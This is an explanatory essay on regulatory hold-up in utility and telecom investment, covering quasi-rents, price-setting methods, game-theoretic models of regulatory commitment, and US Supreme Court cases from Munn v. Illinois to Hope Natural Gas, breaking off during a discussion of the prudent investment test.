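# Regulatory hold-up and commitment in utility and telecom investment

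## Why utility investment is exposed to government

Public utilities supply electricity, gas, water and telephone service, mostly over networks of wires and pipes. The state owns some and private investors own others, but in both cases a government or regulatory agency usually influences what they charge. This puts private investors at risk, because a company has to build its network before it can sell anything and cannot get the money back by leaving. The government can then push prices down or impose new obligations, and the company will still keep the supply running. Economists call this regulatory hold-up. The term also covers the earlier damage done when investors who expect such treatment build too little or stay away. A government that wants private investment in utilities therefore needs commitment, meaning an arrangement that prevents it from breaking its promises later or penalizes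 it for doing so.

### Three features of a utility

A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover by selling an asset or moving it to another use. Many industries have large sunk costs but never face price controls. *The Institutions of Regulation* (Spiller and Tommasi, 2004) attributes utilities' exposure to such controls to the combination of large sunk investments, economies of scale, and a product that nearly everybody buys.

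Three features expose an electricity distribution company to government. Its cables and poles are worth little anywhere else because digging them up costs so much. A second set of wires down the same street would usually be a waste, so one company serves the whole district. Almost every household in the city is a customer. A steel mill is just as hard to move, but a national market normally has room for several mills, and hardly anyone follows the price of steel, although everyone uses it indirectly.

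Utility prices are political because three conditions combine. Sunk costs keep a utility in business when its prices fall. It has few or no rivals, so it is always suspected of monopoly pricing, which gives politicians a respectable reason to intervene. They also have a motive, because the utility's customers are roughly the same people as the electorate.

American state politics in late 2026 showed that motive at work. In November Georgia's voters gave Democrats a majority on the state's utility regulator for the first time in more than 20 years. Swartz (2026), in *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*, linked the result to a backlash over rising power bills. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, had frozen electricity rates on her first day in office. According to Warren (2026), in *NJ Gov. Sherrill warns utilities to keep rates stable*, Sherrill found the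 utilities' case for repairs and upgrades "very compelling" but was sceptical of their case for a decent return to investors. The two are hard to separate, because investors fund upgrades in expectation of a return. Still, a rate freeze alone does not show that a state is taking advantage of investors, since a regulator may do much the same thing to trim an excessive profit as to break a promise.

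Exporters are less exposed to this risk. Spiller points out in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* that holding down the price of something foreigners buy wins no votes at home. A government can still impose special taxes on an exporter, and Spiller gives the example of Jamaican bauxite.

### The quasi-rent of a power plant

Take a plant that costs £1,000m to build, lasts 20 years and has no resale value. Its investors require a return of 8% a year. To repay £1,000m at 8% in 20 equal instalments, the plant has to earn, beyond its running costs,

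£1,000m × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) ≈ £101.9m a year.

Fuel, wages and repairs come to another £60m. Nobody should build the plant, then, without expecting revenue of about £161.9m a year.

Once the plant is built, closing it would save £60m a year in running costs but recover none of the £1,000m investment, so the owner does better to run it at any annual revenue above £60m. The other £101.9m of annual revenue is the quasi-rent, the revenue above running costs that repays the sunk investment. Someone else can take it without making the firm shut down. The quasi-rent is smaller if the plant has resale value. If the owner could sell the turbines abroad for £200m, that part of the investment would not be sunk, and the plant would have to earn roughly £20m a year more to be worth keeping where it is.

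Borrowing the money does not solve the problem. Spiller and Tommasi consider a company financed entirely by debt. If its revenue falls too low to pay the interest, it goes bankrupt and its creditors take over the plant. They face the same choice as the old owners and also keep it running. Lenders can foresee this as well as shareholders can, so they will not lend.

### Taking the money without taking the plant

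Suppose a government wants £70m of the £101.9m each year. It can cut the plant's prices until revenue drops from £161.9m to £91.9m. It can oblige the company to spend £70m a year running lines to remote villages or hiring staff it does not need. Or it can levy a tax that raises the same amount. In each case the owner is left with £31.9m a year above running costs and goes on generating. At 8%, twenty years of £31.9m are worth about £313m, so the owner has lost more than two-thirds of the original £1,000m while keeping full legal title to the plant.

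Spiller uses the term "administrative expropriation" for taking a firm's quasi-rents through prices, duties or other regulation while the firm keeps its property. Spiller and Tommasi judge that in developing countries it has been more common than outright seizure. Azurix, which bought a water concession in the Province of Buenos Aires in 1999 and gave it up two years later, accused the province of doing this.

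Britain's Electricity Generator Levy is a current, though debatable, example of the tax route. It taxes what large generators earn above a benchmark price, which is £82.61 per megawatt-hour in 2026–27. It began in 2023 as a temporary tax, but the Treasury's *Electricity Generator Levy* (2026), a ministerial statement of 21 April, announced a rise in the rate from 45% to 55% and an extension past the scheduled end in 2028. A generator selling at an average of £100 now pays about £9.56 per megawatt-hour, up from £7.83. New stations are exempt if the decision to build came on or after 22 November 2023. HMRC's *Electricity Generator Levy*, a note from the tax authority, explains that the exemption is meant to keep the levy from affecting decisions to invest in them. Existing wind farms will keep running under a tax on surplus earnings because their construction costs are already sunk, but the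 same tax might deter investors from building new ones.

The government argues that high gas prices have given these generators a windfall at no cost to them, and the policy paper *Amended rate of the Electricity Generator Levy* (2026) adds that the benchmark is high by historic standards. This argument is fair if investors never counted on such prices, but weaker if they invested expecting a few very good years to make up for the poor ones. The exemption is also a promise made by an earlier government, and the current government, which has just extended a temporary tax, is now responsible for keeping it.

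### Two ways of setting prices

Most of the danger lies in the routine business of deciding what a utility may charge. Regulators have two main methods. Rate-of-return regulation, the traditional American one, works upwards from the company's costs. Leaving taxes aside, the formula in Jamison, in *Rate of Return Regulation*, is:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

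Depreciation is a yearly charge that gradually repays the original investment. The rate base is the value of the assets on which the regulator allows the company to earn a return, and it shrinks as depreciation accumulates. With depreciation of £50m a year, the £1,000m plant may collect 60 + 50 + 80 = £190m in its first year. By its twentieth year the rate base is down to £50m and the allowed revenue to 60 + 50 + 4 = £114m. Discounted at 8%, the depreciation and return over the whole period are worth exactly £1,000m, so the owner recovers the full investment, provided that the regulator applies the formula honestly in each of the twenty years.

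Each term can fall short of what the company expected. Before regulators let an asset into the rate base, they ask whether the company spent prudently and whether the asset is "used and useful". A handout by IPU-MSU (2017), a utilities institute at Michigan State University, describes the rate of return as "authorized (not guaranteed)". Jamison mentions that when equipment has become cheaper, a regulator may be tempted to set prices high enough to attract investment in new equipment but too low to recover the cost of the old.

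The allowed return depends partly on how a company raises its capital, because lenders accept a lower return than shareholders do. In October 2026 Virginia's governor asked for a six-year rate freeze as a condition of the merger between two power companies, Dominion and NextEra. The governor also wanted to raise the debt share of Dominion's capital from 48% to 60% (Paullin, 2026, *Virginia governor seeks 6-year rate freeze if Dominion-NextEra merger is approved*). If debt cost 5% and equity 10%, that change would lower the average return from 7.6% to 7.0%, or by £6m a year on a rate base of £1,000m. Companies can abandon a merger, so this is milder than imposing new terms on a plant already built, but it gives an idea of how much the debt share can affect a company's return.

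Jamison counts protection from arbitrary price cuts among the advantages of rate-of-return regulation. Its weakness is that a company that recovers its costs has little reason to reduce them. If the allowed return exceeds the true cost of capital, the company also gains by building unnecessary facilities.

The British price cap was an attempt to do better. The economist Stephen Littlechild proposed it in 1983 for the privatisation of British Telecom, and between 1984 and 1991 the government used it for many other utilities, according to the timeline in a lecture by Littlechild (2024). Under the cap, a weighted average of the company's prices may rise each year by no more than

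RPI − X

where RPI is the rise in the retail price index, a measure of general inflation, and X is a number fixed for several years at a time. British Telecom began with an X of 3, so with inflation at 5% its capped prices could go up by 2%. If the owner of the £1,000m plant worked under a cap and got its running costs down from £60m to £50m, it would keep the £10m a year until the next review.

The weak point of a price cap is its periodic review. When British Telecom's cap was reviewed in 1988, the regulator's staff built a financial model of the company and set X at 4.5, the value they expected to eliminate its excess return within four years. Green (1997), in *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?*, notes that this is close to rate-of-return regulation. A fixed interval between reviews gives a company its reason to save money, so investors have to believe that the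 regulator will respect the interval.

In 1995 Littlechild, by then the electricity regulator, gave investors cause for doubt. He had just completed a review that would cut the regional distribution companies' revenue by more than a sixth. One of them, Northern Electric, was fighting off a takeover and promised its shareholders a payout so large that it caused a political row. Littlechild reopened the review in March and three months later announced further price cuts of about 10%. This was legal because one stage of formal consultation remained. Green reports that the companies' share prices later rose, so investors had evidently not lost their quasi-rents, but they had learned that public anger could undo a settlement almost everyone thought was final.

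### How investors protect themselves

The simplest response is to build less. In Bolivia, the private company COBEE supplied La Paz with electricity under a licence that was to expire in 1990. Spiller reports that COBEE practically stopped investing in generation and distribution from 1984, when talks on a new licence were due to start. La Paz had the lowest average electricity prices in the country during this period, and its customers may not have noticed anything wrong for some time.

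Companies that do invest pick projects with high returns and a quick payback. They also skimp on maintenance, which lets them take cash out of a network while its quality declines. Some get customers to pay for the sunk part of the investment. The water cooperative of Santa Cruz, also in Bolivia, wanted customers to commit financing before it would expand.

Investors can also reduce their exposure by choosing a technology that requires less sunk investment. Spiller and Tommasi observe that private telephone companies in Eastern Europe invested first in mobile networks, which they describe as more expensive in the long run and in some respects worse than fixed lines. A mobile network requires much less sunk investment, and the customers buy the handsets. The companies may also have chosen mobile because an operator can put up masts faster than it can wire a city, so the case is consistent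 with the theory but doesn't prove it.

Finally, investors can ask for very high prices at the start. Before Argentina privatised its telephone companies, their charges rose well above international levels. The government later went back on parts of the licences, including the indexation of prices, but the companies stayed profitable because the high initial prices had in effect compensated them in advance. Spiller and Tommasi doubt that such prices can last politically, because people who pay a lot for poor service will not defend the company that provides it.

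Where none of this is enough, the state ends up owning the utility, but the pressure remains. Spiller argues that unstable governments also hold down the prices of public companies and put off investments that would pay off under a later government. He cites Bolivia's public generating company, which was adding small 20-megawatt gas turbines, and a black market where a telephone cost $2,000.

### Where the idea came from

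The analysis grew out of a dispute over whether utilities need regulators. In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz pointed out that even if only one firm can sensibly serve a town, several can bid for the right to do so. A town that gives the franchise to whoever bids the lowest price gets the benefit of competition without a regulator. Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, trace what followed.

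Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, and Goldberg (1976), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts*, separately raised similar objections to franchise bidding. A network needs long-lived, specialised investment, so the franchise has to be a long contract, or the parties will renegotiate after the investment has been made. Nobody can foresee costs and demand over decades, so the contract will have gaps. Filling them requires price adjustments, audits and dispute procedures, so the town ends up recreating most of a regulatory commission. Goldberg treated regulation itself as a long-term contract of this kind, and concluded that many of its problems come from the nature of the service. According to Shavell (2007), in *Contractual Holdup and Legal Intervention*, Goldberg's paper may also have been the first to use the word "holdup" in the economics of contracts.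 Arthur Pigou had already warned by 1932 that a state free to revise a utility's terms would overuse that power and deter investors.

Williamson's own evidence, a cable television franchise that Oakland, California, put out to bid in 1970, shows that a company can also hold up a city. The winner and the city fell out over price, quality and delays, but the city was unwilling to replace the company. Later studies found less trouble. Although only 7 of 3,516 American cable communities changed supplier at renewal, the terms in a sample of renewed contracts were mostly close to those in new ones. Crocker and Masten are cautious about these findings because more than a fifth of the communities in one survey reported serious problems, and none of the studies compared franchising with regulation of the same service.

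There is still disagreement about how much hold-up explains. In Australia, the economist Daryl Biggar has argued that regulation exists mainly to protect customers, who sink their own money into equipment that depends on the network. The Productivity Commission's *The hold-up problem* rejects this because households buy appliances every year, so a network company that exploited this year's buyers would lose next year's sales. The Commission takes the danger to network companies more seriously. Their equipment often lasts 40 to 50 years, and Australia's National Electricity Rules went through 49 versions in seven years. Most of the changes were probably harmless, but no contract guaranteed this.

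The hope of further business can protect a utility, as it does a household, because a government that cheats one investor may not find another. The strength of this protection depends on how soon the government will need another investor. A government that has enough power stations for the next decade and faces an election next year has little to lose by cheating an investor now.

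## The hold-up game between regulator and investor

Economists use game theory to work out when a government has enough to lose to keep its word. They treat the regulator and the investor as players who move in turn, each knowing what the other wants. They solve the game by backward induction, starting with the last decision, working out what the player who faces it will do, and then moving back to the previous player, who can foresee that choice.

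### A game played once

The £1,000m plant from the previous section needs revenue of £161.9m a year, of which £60m covers its running costs. Let its electricity be worth £200m a year to customers. The regulator, who cares only about customers, promises the investor £170m a year. The investor then decides whether to build, and the regulator sets the price afterwards. Discounted at 8% over 20 years, the outcomes are:

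| Outcome | Gain to customers | Gain to investor |
|---|---|---|
| Investor builds, regulator keeps the promise | £295m | £80m |
| Investor builds, regulator cuts revenue to running costs | £1,375m | −£1,000m |
| Investor does not build | £0 | £0 |

The regulator moves last, after the plant is built. At that point, cutting revenue from £170m to £60m gives customers another £1,080m, so the regulator cuts it, even though it may have been sincere when it promised not to. The investor can predict this and does not build, because building would lose £1,000m and not building loses nothing. Both sides end up with zero, although both would have gained if the plant had been built and the promise kept.

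In this table a price cut only moves money from the investor to customers. Blackman and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process*, assume that customers buy more when the price falls, which strengthens the regulator's temptation to cut it. In their example the plant has fixed costs of 700, each unit costs 10 to supply, and customers buy 100 − P units at price P. A price of about 18.6 covers all the costs and gives customers a benefit of 3,313. At a price of 10 their benefit rises to 4,050 and the firm loses 700. The combined gain is 37, because customers now buy extra units that are worth more to them than they cost to supply. So even a regulator who weighs the firm's losses and customers' gains equally would cut the price once the plant was built.

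Customers therefore gain if a pro-consumer regulator can commit to a price before the company invests. The regulator will choose 18.6, because the company would not build the plant at a lower price. If the regulator cannot commit, customers do better with one who favours the industry. Even the monopoly price of 55 would leave them with a benefit of about 1,012, compared with nothing if the company does not invest. A slight bias is enough, since on these numbers a regulator who valued one unit of profit at about 1.12 units of customer benefit would choose 18.6 without any commitment. Levine and Rickman (2003), in *Price Regulation, Investment and the Commitment Problem*, also propose delegating to a regulator of this kind.

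A pro-industry regulator helps only if customers leave the regulator alone after the plant opens. Voters who saw the reason for such a regulator beforehand may then complain angrily about their bills.

### When the regulator will need another plant

The one-shot game leaves out the need for further investment, which Blackman and Zeckhauser think has done most to keep regulators to their word. Customers' future demand serves as a hostage, which they forfeit if the regulator breaks its promise. A regulator will keep its promise if

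value of the investment it would lose + penalty for breaking the promise ≥ quasi-rent it could take

where each term is a present value and the penalty may be political or legal.

Take a network company with £1,000m of investment still to recover, so that the regulator could take quasi-rents worth £1,000m. The equipment wears out at 5% a year and demand grows at 3%. The company therefore has to invest £80m next year, and 3% more each year after that. Every £1 it invests gives customers £1.80 of benefits after running costs, of which they pay £1 back through prices, so they come out 80p ahead. If nobody ever invests again after a broken promise, customers lose

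£80m × 0.8 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03) = £1,280m.

This is more than the £1,000m the regulator could take, and the promise holds without any penalty. Changing one assumption at a time gives less comfortable results:

| Situation | Regulator could take | Customers would lose | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing network | £1,000m | £1,280m | None |
| Growing network whose equipment wears out at only 2% a year | £1,000m | £800m | £200m |
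| No growth, so the company only replaces old equipment | £1,000m | £500m | £500m |
| Spare capacity for ten years, then the same growth | £1,000m | £593m | £407m |
| Growing network, government looking four years ahead | £401m | £38m | £363m |

Spare capacity weakens the promise because customers would not feel the loss of new investment for ten years. A short political horizon weakens it even more, because bills fall at once, while the cancelled investment would have taken years to make much difference. A government that counts only the next four years expects savings of about £401m and a loss of about £38m. A higher discount rate also weakens the promise. If the government discounts the future at 12% instead of 8%, the quasi-rents are worth £765m to it and the lost investment only £544m.

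Salant and Woroch (1992), in *Trigger Price Regulation*, worked out a general version of this game. The regulator sets a price ceiling and the company invests, repeatedly and with no final round. If either departs from the efficient path, the regulator cuts the price to operating cost and the company cuts back its investment. This threat is enough to bring the outcome close to what a planner would choose if interest rates are low and capital wears out fast. Fast wear helps because the regulator soon needs the investor again.

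The regulator's commitment depends on there being no final round. If everyone knows that a certain plant will be the last, the regulator will have nothing to lose after it opens, so no one will build it. The plant before it then becomes the last, so no one will build that one either, and so on back to the present. Blackman and Zeckhauser add that a sustained period without investment can have the same effect. Their example is American electricity in the 1970s and 1980s, when many utilities had overestimated demand and needed no new capital for several years, just as expensive new plants were pushing up bills. In telecommunications, where demand was growing and costs were falling, the regulators' commitment seemed secure.

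### Whether investors would really stay away

The £1,280m in the growing network depends on investors never coming back. Levine and Rickman point out that models of this type usually assume an infinitely long punishment, which is arbitrary. They also note that these models have infinitely many equilibria, so the theory does not predict which one the players will settle on. Investors' threat to stay away is also open to renegotiation. After a breach, the city still wants plants and some investors could still profit from building them, so both sides have a reason to start again.

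If investors come back after five years, customers in the growing network lose only about £270m, far less than the £1,000m the regulator could take. New investors might ask for better terms, which would add to the loss. Blackman and Zeckhauser compare the regulator to a government that has defaulted on its debts and needs to borrow again. Repaying the old debt would be expensive and probably would not fully restore its reputation, so the government offers new lenders some new form of security instead. New lenders can reasonably accept such an offer, so the original investors cannot count on the market to punish the regulator.

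This makes the penalty term more important. In *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions*, Gilbert and Newbery (1994) study a legal source of it. In their repeated game, demand is random and the regulator is tempted to underpay for past investment. They compare rate-of-return regulation with and without a constitutional commitment to an adequate return on prudently invested capital. The commitment sustains efficient investment under a wider range of conditions. By the same test, and under their assumptions, rate-of-return regulation also does better than direct price regulation. Even with the commitment, efficient investment can still fail if the temptation to underpay is large enough relative to the future investment at stake.

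Yossef Spiegel and Daniel Spulber (1994), in *The Capital Structure of a Regulated Firm*, find that debt gives investors some protection. A company that has borrowed heavily will go bankrupt if its price falls too far. If bankruptcy is costly and the regulator cares about the cost, the regulator will allow a higher price to make bankruptcy less likely. Suppose the failure of the £1,000m plant's owner would cost the city £200m in disrupted service. The regulator would then do better to let the company keep up to about £20m a year to pay its lenders than to let it fail. That is only a fifth of the quasi-rent, and underinvestment persists in Spiegel and Spulber's model too. Debt gives no protection if bankruptcy costs the public nothing, as in Spiller and Tommasi's example of creditors who take over a plant and keep it running.

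Companies can also reduce the temptation by building smaller plants more often. Blackman and Zeckhauser point out that a regulator has more to gain from holding up a $1 billion nuclear plant than a $50 million gas turbine, and will need the next turbine sooner. Another approach is to get the regulator's decision before the money is sunk. When a utility buys power from an independent producer through an auction, the regulator approves the result before anyone builds the plant, which makes it awkward to call the purchase imprudent later. Blackman and Zeckhauser are less keen on drastic solutions such as mobile power plants, which would cost too much, or giving a utility the power to tax, which would leave it no reason to keep its costs down.

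### Bad years and broken promises

So far the investor could tell whether the regulator had kept its promise. That is harder when costs or demand are uncertain, because the best promise may involve paying the company less than its costs in some years.

In another of Blackman and Zeckhauser's examples, supplying a unit costs either 10 or 40, with equal probability. The regulator could promise to cover the company's actual costs in each case, but customers do better if it promises to cover them only on average, with a price of 22.5 when costs are low and 48.3 when they are high. The company then makes a profit of 269 when costs are low and a loss of 269 when they are high. This pricing removes about 31% of the waste from charging more than the cost of supply. But an investor facing a loss of 269 cannot easily tell whether it is the bad luck the promise allowed for or the start of an expropriation.

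Gilbert and Newbery, in *Regulation Games*, reach a related result for a repeated game. Rate-of-return policies can support efficient investment with zero expected profit, but they have to under-reward capital in some circumstances. The promise-keeping condition may explain this. When demand is low and plants stand idle, the regulator has little use for new investment, so a promise of full payment then would be the hardest to believe. A promise that allows lower payment then and makes up for it at other times may be more credible. A single year's poor return is therefore weak evidence of hold-up, and one also has to look at how the regulator behaves in good years.

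Blackman and Zeckhauser found some evidence that American regulators did compensate utilities for the bad years. Between 1984 and 1987 the wholesale price of natural gas fell by $1.08 per thousand cubic feet, while the price to households fell by only $0.58. The gas utilities kept about $4.9 billion over three years. In electricity, residential prices rose by 11.5% a year from 1976 to 1980, and the real return on new plant was −3.4%. From 1982 to 1987 prices rose by an average of 3.9% a year, and the return was 6.0%. Their explanation is that customers complain about large increases whether or not costs justify them, but hardly notice when a price should have fallen further, so a regulator can give way to the complaints and repay the company later.

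This is a plausible reading, though the figures do not show that regulators intended any repayment. Some of the gas utilities' gain may have come from a delay in passing on lower costs. Blackman and Zeckhauser also cite a comparison of electricity companies under elected and appointed regulators. Those under appointed regulators earned more in the expensive 1970s and less in the calmer early 1980s, as the theory predicts, but neither difference was statistically significant.

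### A price cap that may change at any time

The repeated games above rely on investors remembering a regulator's past actions and punishing it for them. *Price cap regulation with limited commitment* (Bouvard and Jullien, 2025) models regulation without this memory. A regulator caps the price of access to a network, and an operator decides how much capacity to build. The regulator wants the best outcome for customers over time but can change the cap only at random moments. The longer the average wait between these moments, the stronger its commitment. Both players respond only to the present cap and capacity.

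The benchmark is the long-run incremental cost, or LRIC, the yearly price at which one more unit of capacity just pays for itself:

LRIC = c + (r + δ)C

Here C is the cost of installing the unit, c its yearly running cost, r the discount rate and δ the rate at which equipment wears out. For a telephone line that costs £1,000 to install and £60 a year to run, with r at 8% and δ at 5%, the LRIC is 60 + 0.13 × 1,000 = £190 a year. A regulator that could never change the cap would set it at £190. The operator would serve everyone willing to pay that much and would break even.

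Bouvard and Jullien then give the regulator a single chance to revise the cap. Only two choices make sense. The regulator can leave the cap at £190, and the operator will keep investing, or cut it to £60, and the operator will run the existing lines until they wear out. Which is better for customers depends on how many lines there are. A large network offers years of cheap service even if nobody adds to it, but when the network is small, customers have more to gain from new lines. The regulator will therefore cut the cap if the number of lines is above a certain threshold.

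The operator knows this and may stop building at the threshold. If customers want 400,000 lines at £190, and 1,000 fewer for each extra pound, the threshold in the model is about 311,000 lines. If the operator stops there, 89,000 households that would pay the full cost of a line go without one until the revision. The operator deliberately keeps the network small enough that the regulator still needs its investment. The only sign an outsider would see is a long waiting list, since the price is fair, the operator breaks even and no promise has been broken.

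To get the operator past the threshold, the regulator has to let it recover its money before the cut comes. The cap then has to be higher than

c + (r + δ + λ)C

where λ is one divided by the average wait in years. With an average wait of ten years the minimum is £290, and with five years it is £390. In fact the operator wants somewhat more than this, because it could have stayed small and safe. A regulator with a long average wait will find a moderately higher price worth paying, and the operator will serve everyone at that price until the revision, when the cap drops to £60 and investment stops. If the wait is short, the necessary price would drive away so many customers that the regulator settles for £190 and a network that is too small. The problem disappears only when equipment wears out so fast that the regulator would never want to stop investment.

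If the regulator can revise the cap repeatedly, the outcome depends even more on how long the equipment lasts. If it wears out quickly, there can be an equilibrium where the cap stays at the LRIC and capacity stays constant. In that equilibrium, the operator keeps enough capacity to meet all demand if the regulator is strongly committed, and less if commitment is weaker. The shortfall grows as commitment weakens, until this kind of equilibrium is no longer possible.

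When equipment is durable and the average wait is long enough, the model instead has a cyclical equilibrium. The regulator sets a high cap and the operator builds enough to meet demand. At the next opportunity the regulator cuts the cap to running cost, investment stops, and the network slowly shrinks. Once capacity has fallen to the threshold, the regulator raises the cap at its next opportunity, and building resumes. The operator makes a profit on average over the cycle, so the regulator's weak commitment harms customers rather than the operator. Customers pay more than the LRIC in one phase and run short of capacity in the other.

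Bouvard and Jullien do not fully solve the model for intermediate strengths of commitment, and they do not test it on data. Real cycles of this kind would be hard to distinguish from the usual booms and slumps in construction. The French telecom operator Orange, which helped fund the research, has an interest in the conclusion that regulators who are free to cut prices end up with smaller networks. Anyone can check the proofs, so any bias is more likely to be in the model's assumptions. For example, the model assumes that the regulator knows the operator's costs exactly and that the operator cannot inflate them.

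### What the models leave out

Real regulators do not know a company's costs exactly. Levine and Rickman look at a regulator who sees only total cost and cannot tell how efficient the company is or whether it has invested. A company that reveals low costs this year can expect a lower price next year, so it has a reason to hide them. This ratchet effect adds to the harm from hold-up, because the company holds back both its investment and its efforts to cut costs.

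Bouvard and Jullien set aside uncertainty about demand. *Incentive Regulation of Prices when Costs are Sunk* (Evans and Guthrie, 2004) models a company that must connect every new customer to its network and cannot recover the money when customers leave. In one case, expected demand is flat but has a volatility of 10% a year, and the present value of all the connections the company will have to build is 1.37 times the cost of the initial network. A regulator who allowed only for the initial cost would underpay investors without meaning to exploit them. Evans and Guthrie also find that when the regulator bases prices on the costs of an efficient new network, more frequent price resets increase the owners' risk and so the price they need. Long intervals between reviews may therefore be worthwhile even if the regulator is entirely honest.

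Most of these models treat the government as a single decision-maker with fixed aims and take the size of the penalty as given. In practice, the size depends on a country's courts, legislature and civil service.

The largest omission in the simple game is opportunism by the company. Salant and Woroch (1991), in *Crossing Dupuit's Bridge Again*, assume that the regulator and the firm each exploit what the other can no longer undo. A regulator that has approved a power plant in advance, largely on the company's own information, has given up its main way of keeping the cost down. Blackman and Zeckhauser accept this as a drawback of commitment and think that full commitment may not be efficient. Where a company is not putting sunk capital at risk, they see no reason for the regulator to bind itself, since customers would gain nothing and the company could exploit them. They see the same trade-off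 in charging customers for a plant still under construction. It sets a precedent that investors will get their money back, but a company that is already collecting the money has less reason to finish the plant cheaply.

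## The regulatory compact and the disallowed nuclear plants

In the United States, the courts impose part of the penalty for breaking a promise to utility investors, since they can strike down a price so low that it amounts to confiscation. Lawyers and economists usually call the promise a regulatory compact. The state gives a company the exclusive right to serve a territory. The company must serve everyone there at prices the regulator sets, and in return it gets a fair chance to recover its costs, including a return on its investment.

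Nobody ever signed the regulatory compact, and people disagree about what it contains. Clean Energy Action's *Transcending the “Regulatory Compact”* sums up the industry's version as "you approved it, you have to pay us for it". The group, which campaigns against making customers pay for unprofitable fossil-fuel plants, replies that no statute or court decision contains such a promise. It is largely right on that narrow point, since a regulator's approval has never guaranteed a profit. But the courts have given investors some protection, though the extent of that protection changed several times between 1877 and 1989.

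### From city franchises to state commissions

In the nineteenth century, a gas or streetcar company usually operated under a city franchise, which let it use the streets and often fixed its prices for many years. Cities hoped that competition would also keep the companies in check, but the companies tended to merge. San Francisco had 17 independent streetcar lines in 1893, when one company took over 11 of them, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Market Street Railway Co. v. Railroad Commission of California* (1945). By 1902 a successor controlled that company and five other lines, with 229 miles of track.

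Franchises had the gaps that Goldberg and Williamson later described, and states began to fill them. Wisconsin and New York put electricity and gas companies under state commissions in 1907, and most other states followed. Railroad regulation had provided a model. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Circuit Court Opinions*, Justice John Marshall Harlan remarked in an 1898 railroad case that expert commissions would set fairer rates than legislatures, and many states then created such commissions.

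A commission could revise prices as costs changed, which helped companies during inflation. But investors could no longer rely on a fixed price, and had to trust the commission's judgement or a court's willingness to overrule it.

### The courts begin to review prices

The U.S. Supreme Court's 1877 decision in *Munn v. Illinois* gave investors almost no protection from price regulation. Nine firms controlled Chicago's 14 big grain warehouses and published agreed prices every January. In 1871 Illinois set a maximum price. The law required the owners of one warehouse, built in 1862, to provide the first 30 days of storage for what they had charged for the first 20. They ignored the law and a court fined them.

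The Supreme Court upheld the law. It held that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must let the public control the price. This applied even though the warehouse was older than the law. Owners who objected could stop using the building as a warehouse, and people who feared that legislatures would abuse the power "must resort to the polls, not to the courts".

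Neither remedy is much use to an investor with sunk costs, because closing the warehouse would not recover the money spent on it and customers outnumber shareholders at the polls. The Illinois court had reasoned that owners lose nothing as long as they keep title and possession. Justice Stephen Field answered in dissent that all the benefit of property comes from its use and the fruits of that use, so a state that takes those has taken what matters. Spiller later called this kind of taking administrative expropriation.

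The Court soon moved towards Field's position. By 1890, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *Smyth v. Ames*, it was telling federal judges to review whether state rates were reasonable. Nebraska capped railroad freight rates in 1893. The trial judge found from the state's own figures that, under the caps, none of the railroads would have earned a dollar on local freight in the year to June 1892. In 1898, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *Smyth v. Ames* that the caps were unconstitutional and ruled that a company may ask for a fair return on the fair value of the property it uses for the public. In the Minnesota Rate Cases of 1913, the Court confirmed that the Constitution protects the right to just compensation as well as title to property.

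In *Bluefield Water Works v. Public Service Commission of West Virginia* (1923), the Supreme Court set a standard for how much return was fair, which *Smyth* had left open. The Court found a 6% return too low for a water company and held that a utility should be able to earn what other businesses with similar risks were earning at the same time in the same part of the country. This gave investors an outside benchmark for the rate of return, and regulators still use it.

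The other half of the rule, fair value, worked badly. *Smyth* listed what judges should consider, including the original cost, the present cost of construction, the market value of the company's shares and bonds, and its probable earnings, but did not say how much weight to give each. Power plants and railways are rarely sold, so they have no market price. They can't be valued by their earnings either, because those depend on the prices the court is trying to set. Most cases became arguments about what it would cost to rebuild the whole system.

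### Hope and the overall result

In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped requiring regulators to base rates on the fair value of a company's property. Hope, a subsidiary of Standard Oil, produced and bought gas in West Virginia and sold most of it to distributors in Ohio and Pennsylvania. It wanted a return of at least 8% on a rate base of $66m, based on the cost of rebuilding its property. The federal commission allowed 6.5% on $33.7m, based on the property's original cost less depreciation. This cut Hope's annual income from at least $5.8m to $2.2m. The commission also left about $17m of past spending, mainly on drilling wells, out of the rate base because Hope had already charged most of it to customers as an operating cost.

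The Court upheld the order. Judges would now review an order's total effect instead of each step of the calculation, and if the effect was reasonable, a flaw in the method did not matter. An order would stand if it let the company operate successfully, keep its finances sound, attract capital and compensate investors for their risk. Hope had little basis for complaint on any of these grounds, since over four decades it had earned back the investment in it nearly seven times.

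*Hope* therefore protects a company's overall return, not its investment in any particular asset. Suppose a utility owns ten plants, each with £1,000m still in the rate base, and earns 8% on them, or £800m a year. If the regulator removes one plant from the rate base, the return falls to £720m, or 7.2% on all ten plants. A court will probably let the order stand if the company can still raise capital on those terms, even though investors now earn nothing on the tenth plant. If the company owned only that plant, the same order would leave it with no return, and a court would be much more likely to intervene. A regulator thus has the most freedom to refuse payment for a failed project when the project belongs to a large, healthy company.

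A year later the Market Street Railway, by then failing, tried to rely on *Hope*. California's commission had ordered it to cut its San Francisco fare from seven cents to six. The company valued its property at $41.8m on its books, but the commission used a rate base of $7.95m, the price at which the company had offered to sell its operations to the city. The company objected that it would run at a loss and be unable to attract capital.

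The U.S. Supreme Court said that the transit company could not have attracted capital at any fare. After the fare rose to seven cents, passengers left and revenue kept falling until the war brought riders back. In the Court's view, the Constitution prevents governments from destroying existing value but does not oblige them to restore value that economic forces have already destroyed, even if the original investment was prudent.

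The motor car had overtaken the streetcar company, but the company also competed with the city, which had run its own streetcars since 1912 at a five-cent fare, in places along parallel routes. The Court noted that this competition was serious but did not treat it as a taking. Investors could not count on the Constitution to protect them from every loss that a government helped to cause. This issue arose again when states opened electricity markets to competition in the 1990s.

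### Prudent, or used and useful

*Hope* left regulators free to choose how to treat an investment that went wrong. They have mostly relied on two tests.

In 1923, Justice Louis Brandeis argued for the prudent investment test as an alternative to fair value. He reasoned that investors give the public their capital, not particular pipes or engines, so the company should earn a return on the money it reasonably spent. Regulators who apply this test judge a decision by what the managers could have known when they made it. Customers pay for sensible decisions that turn out badly, while shareholders pay only for foolish or wasteful spending.

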